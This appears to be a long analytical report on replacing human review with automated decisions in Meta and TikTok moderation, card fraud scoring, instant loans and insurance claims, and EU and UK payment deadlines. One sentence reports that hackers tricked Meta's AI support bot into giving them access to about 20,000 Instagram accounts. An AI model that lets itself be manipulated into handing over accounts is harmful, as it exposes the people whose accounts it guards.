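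The average is also much less impressive than some of the results Meta chose for its March announcement. The company said AI had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If both sets of tests used similar methods, the AI must have done much worse on other kinds of content.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess", according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that broke no rules. Users found it harder to get these mistakes corrected because Meta had shrunk or closed the teams that used to help.

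Meta's figures and the employees' accounts could both be accurate. Suppose 80% of decisions concern posts in English, and human reviewers make mistakes equally often in every language. If the AI makes 30% fewer mistakes in English and 55% more in other languages, it makes 13% fewer overall:

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 1.55 = 0.87

People who moderate in Swahili or Greek would then see the system getting worse while the company's average improved.

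The employees' accounts have limits too. Staff who handle complaints mostly see the system's failures, and some may fear for their jobs. A few interviews are evidence of the kinds of mistakes the AI makes, but they can't establish how often it makes them.

Meta's tests may also be out of date. In June, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reported the same 13% and 10%, and said Meta had recently told staff to replace Google's Gemini model with its own, Muse Spark. In November, Meta repeated both figures as the results of its "latest tests". The new model may have performed exactly as well as the old one, or Meta may have reused the earlier results.

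Replacing reviewers could also make later models harder to train. Current models learned partly from human decisions on appeals, according to heise online. With fewer people making these decisions, Meta will have fewer new examples of slang, satire and scams to train on.

Some failures don't show up in a test of moderation decisions. Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. Human support staff fall for tricks too, but a trick that works on one of them won't necessarily work on the rest.

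### TikTok's cuts in London, Berlin and Dublin

TikTok has both automated work and moved it to other offices and contractors. In 2025 it planned to cut 150 trust and safety jobs in Berlin and 15 in its live-streaming division. AI or outside companies would take over the work, according to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that tracks job losses. The staff went on strike.

That August, TikTok put more than 400 jobs at risk in London. The Independent reported that it planned to move the work to other European offices and outside companies and to expand its use of AI. Agency workers in other countries would replace some of the moderators, according to a Sky News report carried by Radio Royal.

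TikTok told a committee of British MPs that the changes would make moderation more effective by using AI, outside specialists and teams closer to local markets. It gave them no data to support this, according to MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025). TikTok was in the best position to provide such data, though its failure to do so doesn't prove that moderation would get worse.

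In July 2026 TikTok planned further cuts of 667 posts in Ireland, mainly in trust and safety, according to Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026). Other reports put the loss at about 300 because TikTok also planned 320 new posts, as The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) explains. The plan included moving quality checks to other regional offices, according to the Irish Examiner's *TikTok considers 300 more job cuts in Ireland* (2026). In September TikTok announced another round of cuts in Dublin.

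TikTok said it was centralising staff in "key operating hubs" and didn't blame AI for the July cuts, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). The Dublin staff whose jobs were threatened included people who write the rules, experts on local languages and specialists in child abuse and violent extremism, according to a union letter that Israel quotes. These people do much more than decide whether to remove individual videos, so an AI system that could only do that wouldn't replace them.

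TikTok also points out that software already does most of its moderation. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. At a minute each, about 200 people could review the other 3%, about 5.6 million videos, in three months. TikTok has thousands of moderators, so most of their time must go on other work, such as reviewing videos they decide to leave up, handling appeals and checking the software. The 97% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many moderators TikTok could do without.

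### Cost, accuracy, speed or protecting moderators

The clearest evidence of a cost motive is that TikTok moved some jobs from London to agency workers abroad rather than to machines. Someone still has to watch each video, so the move doesn't make decisions faster. Accuracy could improve if the new reviewers know the local language better, as TikTok suggested, but that seems an unlikely reason to move the review of British posts out of London. Lower wages are a more plausible reason, though TikTok may also have wanted fewer offices to manage.

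The motives are harder to separate when AI replaces the reviewer, because a good system could be cheaper, faster and more accurate while also sparing people from disturbing material. We could learn more from what Meta does when these aims conflict. If AI is cheaper but less accurate in Swahili, for example, Meta's own condition requires it to keep using people. The employees' accounts suggest that it may not always have done so, but only error rates for each language could show whether it did.

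Protecting moderators is a benefit whatever the company's motive. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that the job involved videos of rape, terrorism, self-harm and the sexual abuse of children. RMIT reports that 140 former moderators at one contractor had been diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. But protecting moderators can't explain all of Meta's plan, which also covers advertisements, and few of those are likely to traumatise anyone. A company whose main aim was to protect its moderators would automate the most graphic queues first and give the remaining moderators more time and better care.

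Speed matters for some of the work. Meta describes an AI system that prevented the theft of an account after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A thief could do a lot of damage while such a case waited for a human reviewer. But the June figures cover requests that Meta had been sending to people, often at outside companies, so it had already accepted the time a person takes to review them.

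## Card payment authorization, where time and volume both rule people out

When someone pays by card in a shop, their bank typically has 5 to 15 seconds to approve or refuse the payment. That is too short for a person to review the account carefully, although a trained person could decide a loan, an insurance claim or a flagged post before its deadline. Spending even half a minute on each card payment would also take more than a million people.

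### From the till to the bank and back

When a customer pays by card, the shop's terminal reads the card and sends a request to the acquirer, the shop's bank. The acquirer forwards it to a network such as Visa, as PYMNTS's *How AI Helps Visa ‘Step In’ (Smartly) When Issuers Go Offline* describes. The network forwards it to the issuer, the customer's bank, which approves or refuses it and replies by the same route.

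A US patent application, *System, Method, and Computer Program Product for Dynamic Authorization Response Timeout* (2023), adds up the time this takes:

total time = 2 × (travel + processing on the way) + issuer's decision

Travel time covers the three links between the four organisations, and processing time covers the work at the acquirer and the network. Both count twice because the answer has to come back. The application cites a benchmark of two seconds for a typical chip payment and an older one of 8 to 13 seconds.

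Each organisation waits only so long for the next one. The application gives these examples for payments in shops:

| Who waits | For an answer from | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Issuer | 5 seconds in Europe, 10 in the US, 15 elsewhere |
| Acquirer | Network | 25 seconds or more |
| Terminal | Acquirer | 120 seconds, or 150 with a cloud connection |

If the issuer misses its deadline, the network answers in its place. If no answer reaches the terminal in time, the shop cancels the sale or asks for another form of payment. The terminal then sends a reversal so that the issuer, if it had approved the payment, can correct the customer's balance.

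### What the fraud score receives and returns

Visa scores each payment request for its risk of fraud as it passes through the network. The software looks at more than 500 attributes of the payment and two years of the account's history, according to Visa's *Fraud protection you can bank on* (2024), a promotional case study. Scoring took about one millisecond, according to Visa (2019). The issuer receives the score and decides whether to approve the payment, refuse it or flag it for follow-up with the cardholder.

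Card companies can also use Falcon, a fraud detection system from FICO (the successor to Fair, Isaac). It takes 40 to 60 milliseconds and performs 15,000 calculations, according to FICO's *How Fast Is Card Fraud Detected?*. Its inputs include the amount, the time of day, the merchant, the location, the type of terminal and the account's history. If a card paid for groceries in Leeds at noon, for example, Falcon should score a 12:20 request for a $900 camera in another country as suspicious.

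These are the companies' own figures and may not cover the same work, so they don't show that Visa's software is 50 times faster than FICO's Falcon. But both systems finish in less than the roughly 131 milliseconds a person takes to notice that a request has appeared on a screen.

Issuers check for fraud, but most refusals happen because the customer has too little money or has reached a limit on the account, according to Visa's *Smarter STIP*, a paper on its backup system. Comparing a price with a balance takes no judgement, so a person would add nothing to those decisions even with more time.

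### When the bank doesn't answer in time

The network's backup decision is called stand-in processing, or STIP. It is as old as Visa's network and takes milliseconds, according to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*. In its traditional form, the network applies rules that the issuer wrote in advance, such as a maximum number of purchases, so people have already made part of the decision, as they have with an airbag's threshold.

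Issuers tend to write cautious rules for stand-in processing, because they can't check the account when the rules are applied. Visa reports that stand-in processing approved 67% of payments, compared with 93% when issuers decided themselves. It also counted 101 million payments a year during outages. If the same gap applied to all of them, about 26 million payments a year would have been refused that the issuer would have approved. In February 2019 a large Canadian processor was offline for eight hours and all 600,000 payments failed. At the usual approval rate of 93%, about 558,000 of them would have gone through.

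In October 2020 Visa introduced a model that imitates each issuer's past decisions, including the issuer's earlier decisions on the same account. Visa says the model agrees with issuers more than 95% of the time, though a rule that approved every payment would agree with them 93% of the time. Mastercard sells a similar service that uses more than 200 variables, according to Mastercard's *Payment resiliency*.

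Stand-in processing also takes over when a bank is working but slow. The patent application describes an issuer that took more than ten seconds to answer each of 64,486 payments, or 0.336% of its total. Many of those answers arrived at around 11 seconds, just after the network stopped waiting. The application says approval rates fall by about 20% under stand-in processing, which here would mean roughly 13,000 extra refusals. It estimates that the issuer could have answered a large portion of these payments itself with two more seconds, and proposes a model that predicts when waiting longer is worthwhile.

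### How many reviewers would it take?

Visa's case study, which uses figures from around 2022, refers to 160 billion transactions a year, or about 5,100 each second. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, about 150,000 reviewers would have to be on duty at all times.

The number of transactions has since grown by more than 70%. Visa's *Operational Performance Data* (2026) counts 274.8 billion in the year to June 2026, including cash withdrawals. The table assumes that each reviewer works 1,800 hours a year. It uses the two hourly rates that contractors charged for reviewers in Kenya and the US.

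| | Around 2022 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 160 billion | 274.8 billion |
| Transactions per second | 5,100 | 8,700 |
| Reviewers on duty | 152,000 | 261,000 |
| Full-time staff | 741,000 | 1.27 million |
| Annual cost at $12.50 an hour | $17 billion | $29 billion |
| Annual cost at $50 an hour | $67 billion | $115 billion |

These figures are for an average second, but purchases are spread very unevenly over time. Visa says its software can score 65,000 transactions a second, and matching that capacity would take almost two million reviewers on duty at once. Visa's transactions also grew by 9% in the year to June 2026, and by 10% in the following quarter, according to Morningstar's *Visa Reports Higher 4Q Profit on Payment Volumes, Transactions Growth* (2026). At 9% growth, Visa would have to hire another 115,000 reviewers within a year.

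At low enough wages, having people review every transaction could cost less than the fraud they would prevent. Visa credits its software with preventing $26 billion of fraud a year across the 160 billion transactions, or about 16 cents per transaction. Thirty seconds of a reviewer's time costs 42 cents at $50 an hour but 10 cents at $12.50. If no software existed and people caught the same fraud, reviewing everything would pay for itself at any wage below about $19.50 an hour.

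More recent figures give almost the same result. Visa (2025) said it blocked $40 billion of attempted fraud in 2024, and Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 233.8 billion transactions in the 2024 financial year. That is about 17 cents of blocked fraud per transaction, though the $40 billion reflects all of the work of Visa's risk department, not just the score. Both fraud totals may overstate the losses avoided, since a thief who tries the same card five times may count as five attempts.

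But the software does exist, so a human check is worth only the extra fraud it would catch. In 2019 Visa put its global fraud rate at less than 0.1%. The average payment in the year to June 2026 was $46, so if that rate still applies, less than 5 cents of fraud per payment gets past the existing checks. At either hourly rate, reviewers would cost more than they saved, even if they caught all of that fraud and never made a mistake.

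### Why unlimited staff wouldn't help

Even if an issuer could afford to have a trained reviewer free for every card payment, the review would take 30 seconds and the issuer has at most 15 to decide, so card payments fail the staffing test.

A reviewer working quickly might manage a hurried guess before some of these deadlines, but couldn't take in two years of purchases. At an average reading speed, a person can read about 40 words in ten seconds, the US limit. That might be enough to notice a $900 camera bought in the wrong country, and some content moderators do work at that pace. In Europe's five seconds, a reviewer could read about 20 words and would have almost no time left to decide. The limit also includes the time the request takes to reach the issuer and return.

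If the deadline were a minute, the same reviewer could easily decide in time, and the obstacle would again be volume and cost, as it once was for card payments.

### Telephone calls, printed lists and floor limits

Before electronic networks, a shop assistant checked a card by looking for its number in a printed list of lost, stolen and overdue cards. For a large purchase, the assistant also phoned an authorization centre, where a clerk looked up the account and approved or refused the purchase. If a different bank had issued the card, the clerk might have to phone that bank too. The customer could wait at the till for several minutes.

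Shops didn't phone about every purchase. Each had a floor limit, an amount below which it could accept a card without asking for approval. The sensible limit depends on the cost of a call:

floor limit = cost of a call ÷ probability that the card is bad

Suppose the assistant and the clerk each earn $10 an hour and spend three minutes on a call, which then costs $1. If one card in 500 is bad, skipping the call loses an average of 0.2% of the price, so a call is worth making only for purchases above $500. People had time to check smaller purchases, but checking them cost too much.

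A thief who knew the floor limit could keep each purchase below it until the next list came out. With a $50 limit, a weekly list and ten purchases a day, the thief could spend almost $3,500 on one card.

An electronic authorization check costs so little that even the purchase of a cup of coffee can be checked. Much of today's volume of authorizations therefore exists because machines made each one cheap, just as credit scoring let lenders assess millions of people who had never applied for a loan. Automation also shortened the deadline, because customers who once waited minutes for a phone call have got used to waiting two seconds.

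### Who sets the deadline?

Someone chose the time limits in the patent application and could choose others. The limits vary too much to be physical deadlines. A US issuer has 10 seconds to answer a payment request from a shop but 25 seconds to answer one from a cash machine, even though the messages travel between the same computers. A European issuer has 5 seconds for either.

The equipment would allow much more time. The application calculates that if a terminal waits 120 seconds and everything except the issuer's answer takes ten, the issuer could have up to 110 seconds. A 30-second human review would easily fit. (This assumes that the acquirer waits as long as the terminal does. An acquirer that gave up after 25 seconds would have to change its own limit first.)

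The problem, according to the application, is that "no consumer wants to wait for 110 seconds". People queuing behind would have to wait as well. Suppose a supermarket till takes two minutes per customer and one arrives every two and a half minutes, so that the till is busy 80% of the time. Adding a 30-second review to each sale would keep it busy 100% of the time, and the shop would need 25% more tills to get back to 80%. Every hour of reviewing would also take up an hour of customers' time, which isn't in the wage bill above.

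Banks could avoid most of this cost by referring only their most doubtful payments to people. If they referred one in 1,000 of the 274.8 billion transactions, they would need about 1,270 full-time reviewers worldwide, costing $115 million a year at $50 an hour. Only one customer in 1,000 would have to wait. Banks have had a similar option, since they could answer a request with a code that told the shop to phone them.

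The deadline rules people out only as long as networks, shops and customers want nearly every payment to finish in seconds. They have good reasons to want that, but the deadline is still a choice. The question of who chose the deadline also applies to instant bank transfers.

### Online orders can wait

When someone shops online, the issuer still answers the payment request within seconds, but no queue is waiting behind the shopper, so the shop can hold the order and have someone check it before it ships. If an order arrives at six in the evening and the van comes at nine the next morning, the reviewer has 15 hours to compare the delivery address with earlier orders or phone the customer.

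Suppose a shop gets 2,000 orders a day and holds the riskiest 2% for review. At ten minutes each, those 40 orders take less than seven hours, so one person can review them. At $50 an hour, each review costs $8.33. If the shop bears the loss from fraud, a perfectly accurate review of a $200 order is worth paying for when the chance of fraud is above about 4%. For a $20 order, the threshold is about 42%, so the shop would usually do better to let the software decide.

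This doesn't work for everything sold online. A customer who buys a film or a gift card expects it immediately, and the shop can't recover a gift card that a thief has already spent. A shop that delayed these sales would lose customers to competitors that didn't. How long a person has to decide therefore depends mainly on when the shop hands over the goods, rather than on how quickly the bank answers.

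### Analysts who check alerts afterwards

Banks also employ analysts to investigate suspicious payments after the automatic decision. The analysts are usually too late to stop the first fraudulent purchase, but they can block the card before the next one. If a shortage of analysts leaves an alert waiting for three hours, a thief who spends $200 every half hour can spend another $1,200.

Because fraud is rare, most alerts are false, and there can easily be more alerts than analysts can check. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day, of which 5,000 are fraudulent, and its software flags 80% of the frauds and 0.5% of the honest payments. It then produces 4,000 correct alerts and about 50,000 false ones, so about 7% of alerts are fraud. Fifty analysts who spend ten minutes on each alert can check 2,400 in an eight-hour day, or about 4% of the total. Checking them all would take more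 than 1,100 analysts.

The order in which the 50 analysts check alerts therefore makes a large difference. If they picked alerts at random, they would find about 180 frauds a day. If they started with the highest-scoring alerts, and half of the top 2,400 were fraud, they would find 1,200. So fraud researchers often judge a model by how many frauds it puts among the few alerts that analysts have time to check. A model that is more accurate across all payments can still be worse by this measure.

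Reviewing an alert with a lower fraud score first can sometimes prevent a larger loss. An alert with a 90% chance of fraud on a $20 purchase has an expected loss of $18, while one with a 20% chance on a $2,000 purchase has an expected loss of $400. A bank should also count what the thief could still spend on the card, which may be far more than the first purchase.

Limited capacity also affects what the software learns. Analysts judge an alert within hours, but a fraud that nobody checks may look like an honest payment until the customer notices it on a statement weeks later. The software therefore gets quick corrections only for the kinds of payment it already flags. Checking a few random payments as well would help little. The software misses 1,000 frauds among nearly 10 million unflagged payments, so analysts who checked 120 unflagged payments a day would find a fraud about every 12 weeks.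 They would learn more from checking payments that fell just short of triggering an alert.

### False declines

A false decline is a refusal of an honest payment. Banks could stop more fraud by refusing every suspicious purchase, but in the example above that would mean refusing 50,000 honest ones a day to stop 4,000 frauds.

The bank may still lose less money by refusing too many payments. As with loan applications, the cut-off depends on *A*, the loss from a wrong approval, and *R*, the loss from a wrong refusal. Refusing is cheaper when the chance of fraud is above *R*/(*A* + *R*).

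Suppose the bank loses $46 on a fraudulent purchase of that amount and earns 1%, or 46 cents, on an honest one. It should then refuse any payment with more than a 1% chance of being fraud. At that cut-off, it turns away 99 honest customers for each thief. If a false decline also costs the customer and the shop $5 in lost time and sales, the cut-off should be about 11%, at which the bank turns away eight honest customers for each thief.

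The bank does have some reason to care about customers it wrongly refuses, because they may stop using its card. Visa, promoting its own fraud score, cites a study by the research firm Javelin in which 51% of cardholders affected by a false decline paid with another card at the same shop. The shop kept those sales, but a competing bank may have gained a regular customer. The other 49% weren't necessarily all lost sales, since some of those cardholders may have paid in cash.

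False declines are also harder to count than fraud. Customers usually report fraud because they want their money back, but a customer whose payment is wrongly declined may use another card and never tell the bank. The 7% of payments that issuers refuse doesn't show how many declines are false, since most are due to balances and limits.

The cheapest remedy is often to ask the cardholder, who already knows whether the payment is genuine. A bank can message the customer's phone and, if they confirm the purchase, approve a second attempt while they are still at the till. This requires no analyst, and the bank also learns from each reply whether its software was right. This check fails when the customer doesn't have their phone with them or when a thief has stolen it along with the card.

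## Instant loans, claims and transfers under deadlines that firms and laws set

Some lenders and insurers now promise decisions in seconds, which is too soon for human review, although they could take a day to decide on a small loan or a week to decide on a claim for a stolen bicycle. Laws can also set deadlines this short. The EU gives banks ten seconds to complete an instant transfer, while the UK lets them hold a suspicious payment for days.

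### How one firm's promise becomes everyone's deadline

Suppose two lenders, A and B, have 1,000 customers each. At both, a person reviews every application, which takes a day, and the lender earns $100 per customer after paying for the review. Lender A then switches to software that decides instantly. It makes more bad loans, so its profit falls to $80 per customer, but 400 of B's customers move to A because they don't want to wait.

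| | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both take a day | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Only A is instant | $112,000 | $60,000 |
| Both are instant | $80,000 | $80,000 |

B earns $80,000 if it matches A and $60,000 if it doesn't, so it does better by matching. Both lenders then earn less than they did at the start, but either would lose customers if it went back to human review while the other did not.

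Some evidence suggests that borrowers pay more for faster loans. *In Unsecured Lending, Speed Can Mean Higher Profits*, by the consultancy Curinos, covers borrowers with credit scores of 740 or more. Over two quarters, the fastest lenders raised the average rate they charged these borrowers by one percentage point, while other lenders' average rate fell by 0.2 points. On a $10,000 loan, an extra point is worth up to $100 a year, enough to pay for two hours of review at $50 an hour. But the fastest lenders may differ in other ways, such as having better-known brands.

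A lender that automates mainly to save money can also advertise the speed as a bonus.

### MYbank's one-second decision

MYbank, an online bank that grew out of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, opened in 2015 and lends mainly to small businesses. The bank says that under its "310 model", applying on a phone takes less than three minutes, approval takes less than one second, and no employee takes part. Fortune (2019) reported that by mid-2019 MYbank had lent 2 trillion yuan ($290 billion) to nearly 16 million small firms.

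MYbank can decide so quickly because it already has much of the information it needs. According to the World Bank's private-sector arm (IFC, 2020), MYbank's software uses more than 3,000 variables, including repayment data from Alibaba's payment service Alipay, and only 1% of the bank's loans default.

China Daily (2019) reported that about 73% of applicants get a loan on their first attempt. If no employee is involved in refusals either, software alone rejects the other 27%, though some of them presumably get a loan later.

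Cost explains the lack of human review better than speed does, because a borrower who has just spent three minutes applying would hardly notice if the decision took five seconds instead of one. China Daily reports that automation cut the cost of issuing a loan from 2,000 yuan to 2.3 yuan. On a 10,000-yuan loan, the bank would have to charge 20% to recover the old cost. MYbank had about 300 employees around 2017, half of them technicians, according to Zhang and Woo. Spending ten minutes on one application from each of the 16 million firms would have taken about 370 full-time reviewers four years.

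Other Chinese lenders soon offered similar speeds. By 2019 the country's second-largest lender had an app that could process an application for a loan of up to 5 million yuan in two minutes, and units of Tencent and Ping An offered services like MYbank's, according to PYMNTS's *Jack Ma’s Digital Bank Offers Three-Minute Loans To SMBs*. In Malaysia, Maybank (a different bank) began approving personal loans instantly and paying them out within ten seconds, according to Fintech News Malaysia's *Maybank Offers Digital Personal Loans With Disbursements in 10 Seconds* (2022).

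### "As little as" two seconds

Some firms advertise their fastest cases and leave the slower ones to people. Lemonade, a US insurer with about three million customers, has a bot that pays claims "in as little as two seconds". In its annual report for 2025, Lemonade says that the bot takes 96% of customers' first reports of a loss, but that only about 55% of claims are automated from start to finish. The bot assigns the rest to claims staff, either because it isn't authorised to settle them or has found a possible problem. It chooses the person by expertise, workload and schedule.

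About 41 of every 100 claims therefore start with the bot but still need a person. That person could take a week without Lemonade breaking a promise, because two seconds is only its best case. The 55% is also a share of claims rather than of money. If the automated claims averaged $200 and the others $4,000, software would handle about 6% of the money.

Some lenders also promise fast decisions. Fast Cash, a loan of up to $2,000 with no credit score check, offers a decision in as little as 60 seconds, according to the behavioural research organisation ideas42 (2025). That figure doesn't show how many applicants wait longer. A quick mortgage approval may not bring the money much sooner, since the online lender that could approve an application in eight minutes still took weeks to close a loan.

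### What customers gain from speed

Speed matters most to people who need money urgently. In Ghana, people often use digital loans for unexpected medical bills and school fees, according to Women's World Banking's *Overindebtedness* (2025). A parent who must pay before a hospital will treat their child is more likely to have hours than seconds to get the money.

*Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023) cites studies in which digital credit helped Kenyan households cope with setbacks and improved Nigerian borrowers' well-being. These are good reasons to offer such loans, but they don't show that getting a loan in one minute is better than getting the same loan the next day.

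A quick insurance payment can save a customer from borrowing. Suppose a thief steals a courier's $500 bicycle and the insurer takes ten days to pay. If the courier borrows $500 at an annual rate of 479%, the highest rate at the Mexican lender that Burlando and colleagues studied, ten days' interest comes to about $66.

Lenders may also fear that slow service will make applicants give up. At the Mexican lender, people who had to wait about ten extra hours for their money were no more likely to cancel. But they had already finished applying, and cancelling meant contacting customer service, so a slow application form might still drive people away.

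### A slower loan in Mexico

The Mexican lender made online loans of about $75 to $150 for seven to 30 days. It told customers they could get a loan in "minutes", but first-time borrowers waited 24 hours on average and repeat borrowers waited nine hours. Software gave preliminary approval while the customer was still online. For first-time borrowers, an employee then phoned to verify their identity. Approved loans went into a spreadsheet, which an employee sent to the bank in batches two to four times a day, and the bank paid the borrowers immediately.

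The batches created a natural experiment. Suppose one person applies at 1:00 and another at 1:30, processing takes an hour and 45 minutes, and the employee sends a batch at 3:00. The first loan is ready at 2:45 and goes out with the batch. The second is ready at 3:15 and may have to wait until the next morning. Borrowers didn't know when batches would go out, so those who just missed one should otherwise resemble those who just made it.

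Burlando and colleagues compared these groups using 11,512 loans from November 2018 to May 2019. They had no record of the batches, so they reconstructed them from payment times and used the last application in each batch to estimate its cut-off. They left out loans from the 20 minutes after each estimated cut-off because too many came from riskier borrowers whose applications had taken unusually long to process.

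Missing a batch added 9.8 hours to the wait, roughly doubling it, and raised the share of borrowers who repaid by 5.6 percentage points. Since about 27% of all borrowers defaulted, this was a 21% fall in defaults. The abstract of the published version (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2025, *Journal of Development Economics*) gives the same 21% for a wait of twenty hours instead of ten.

The true effect could be much smaller or larger, because the standard error of 2.4 points implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 10 points, or a fall in defaults of between 3% and 39%. In a simple comparison of all loans, repayment is instead slightly lower after longer waits. Burlando and colleagues argue that this comparison is misleading because applications with mistakes take longer to process and may come from people who are less likely to repay.

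### Why would waiting help people repay?

The delay probably changed how people used or repaid the money. It didn't work by driving away risky borrowers, since it had no detectable effect on cancellations.

Burlando and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that some borrowers changed their plans. A borrower might decide overnight not to gamble the money, or might discuss it with their partner. The improvement was concentrated among married borrowers who had to wait until the next day. Unmarried borrowers and married borrowers who got their money later the same day showed almost no effect. This pattern is consistent with couples discussing the loan, but the lender's records don't show what anyone discussed or bought.

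The delay may also have stopped some borrowers from spending the money badly, for example because the match they wanted to bet on was over. The default rate fell by 14.2 points among borrowers with good credit scores, compared with 3.3 among the others. Those with good scores could probably have got cheaper, slower credit elsewhere, so they may have chosen this lender because they were in a hurry. But they could also have borrowed from a second lender while they waited and used that money to repay the first. In that case, their total debt would have grown even though the default rate fell.

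The loans sat in a spreadsheet for the extra hours and nobody checked them again, so the study isn't evidence that human review improves lending. The delay also surprised borrowers. If a law required every lender to wait twenty hours, borrowers could plan for it, perhaps by applying a day earlier to fund the same bet.

The lender itself could gain from delaying loans. Suppose it lends 1,500 pesos, a borrower who repays owes 2,000, and one who defaults pays nothing. At the average repayment rate of 73.3%, the lender loses 34 pesos per loan before other costs. If that rate rises by 5.6 percentage points, the lender makes 78 pesos per loan. Burlando and colleagues also found no sign that delayed borrowers were less likely to return. But these borrowers had chosen the lender before they knew about the delay. A lender that advertised "money tomorrow" might lose them to a competitor before they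 applied, as in the example of the two lenders.

The Center for Financial Inclusion (2024) warns that the speed and ease of digital lending create new risks for customers, especially vulnerable ones. A lender can give applicants time to think without refusing anyone a loan, for instance by asking them to confirm the next morning and letting them skip the wait in an emergency.

### Ten seconds to move money in the EU

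Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), an instant euro transfer must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the sender's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to accept such transfers since January 2025 and offer to send them since October 2025. They can't charge more for instant transfers than for ordinary ones. If the sender's bank gets no confirmation within ten seconds, it must immediately put the money back in the sender's account.

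Lawmakers wanted people and small businesses to get their money without waiting, according to the European Parliament's *Ensuring euro money transfers arrive within ten seconds*. At least a third of EU payment providers hadn't offered instant transfers, so lawmakers thought the market was moving too slowly towards a common deadline.

Ten seconds is too short for an employee to investigate a transfer, and card payments also leave too little time. If a bank becomes suspicious, it can reject the transfer and phone the customer, who can then send it again, but it can't hold the transfer while it calls.

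According to the regulation, this had already caused problems with sanctions checks. Banks compared the names on each transfer with lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen, which flagged a very large number of transfers, mostly by mistake. Staff couldn't check them in time, so banks rejected them. The regulation now requires banks to check their customers against these lists at least once a day, instead of checking each instant transfer. Staff can then investigate a possible match before the customer tries to send any money.

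Before the ten seconds begin, the bank must also check that the name a customer enters matches the account number, and warn the customer if it doesn't. If the name almost matches, the bank shows the account holder's real name. The customer can take as long as they like to decide whether to go ahead. The check helps against a fraudster who pretends to be the customer's landlord, but not against one who persuades the customer to pay a stranger under the stranger's real name.

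The duty to send instant transfers is little more than a year old, so its effect on fraud isn't yet clear.

### Up to four business days in the UK

UK banks also move money almost instantly, but since 30 October 2024 they have been able to hold a payment for longer if they suspect that someone tricked the customer into sending it. The law firm CMS gives the extra time as up to 72 hours in *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*.

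*Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, explains when a bank can delay a suspicious payment. The bank must establish reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of the business day after it receives the order, and an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. It can then hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. If a customer orders a payment on Monday morning, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to find grounds and until the end of Friday to decide.

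The bank can use the delay only to contact the customer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank. It must normally tell the customer why it is holding the payment, and release the money as soon as it establishes that the payment should go ahead. It also has to cover any interest or late fees that the delay causes, but not wider losses, such as a missed investment, which fall on the customer even if the payment was legitimate.

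With four days available, the obstacle to human review becomes cost. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports about 35,000 scam payments a month, and its figures imply an average of roughly £660 each. If banks held all of them, plus ten honest payments for each scam, and spent half an hour reviewing each payment, they would need about 1,270 full-time staff. At a hypothetical £25 an hour, the reviews would cost £138 per scam, so they would save more than they cost if they stopped more than about one scam in five.

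UK banks have a strong reason to try, because a rule that took effect three weeks before the delay law requires them to refund most scam victims up to £85,000. The sender's and recipient's banks share the cost. Frontier Economics found that after the rule took effect, the value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

Frontier Economics considers the refund rule a key cause of that fall, partly because scams fell most at the banks where they had been most common. Its presentation of the results, *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), lists the delay law as outside the evaluation's scope. Delays may also have contributed, but the fall doesn't measure their effect, because the two rules started too close together to separate by date. Stronger controls also seem to have made some payments harder, though the evaluation found little evidence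 of wider harm to customers or businesses.

Losses from these scams rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, according to data from the banking industry body UK Finance (Seers, 2026), whereas Frontier Economics found an improvement. The results differ largely because UK Finance counts a scam when a bank closes the victim's claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. People who fall for a fake investment may not realise for a year or more, so many of the losses in the 2025 figures probably date from before the new rules. For the same reason, Frontier Economics can't yet say whether long-running scams have declined.

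### How to tell a set deadline from a physical one

A deadline is set rather than physical if someone chose it. Whether a set deadline is worth keeping depends on what people would lose if it were twice as long, and who would bear that loss.

| Deadline | Who chose it | Loss from doubling it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side airbag, 10–20 milliseconds | Nobody | The bag may deploy too late | The occupant |
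| MYbank's decision, 1 second | The bank | Almost none | Almost nobody |
| Loan in Mexico, about 10 hours | The lender | Some urgent bills go unpaid, though fewer borrowers default | Borrowers |
| EU instant transfer, 10 seconds | EU lawmakers | Slightly longer waits, mainly in shops | Customers and shops |
| UK hold on a suspicious payment, 4 business days | UK lawmakers | Honest payments arrive later | Senders and recipients |

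A very short deadline is better tested by doubling it until a person could do the job than by doubling it once, which may do almost no harm but still leave no time for a person. If a proper review takes ten minutes, MYbank's one second has to be doubled ten times, to about 17 minutes, and the EU's ten seconds six times, to almost 11 minutes. For most business loans, a 17-minute wait would still do little harm. The EU's deadline is sensible for a customer at a shop till, where 11 minutes would be far too long, but it may be needlessly short for someone sending their savings to a new account, who might welcome the wait as a precaution.

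A firm that cites an emergency to defend a short deadline may still have time for a review. If a borrower applies at noon for a loan to pay a hospital by six in the evening, the lender has nearly six hours to decide. That is too short for a review that takes until the next day, but long enough for one that takes ten minutes.

When firms compete, it is harder to say who bears the loss. If one of the two lenders in the earlier example went back to taking a day, it would lose $20,000 in profit, and its former customers would borrow from the other. If a law made both take a day, each would earn $100,000 again and make fewer bad loans. Customers with a good reason to want the money at once would then bear the loss.

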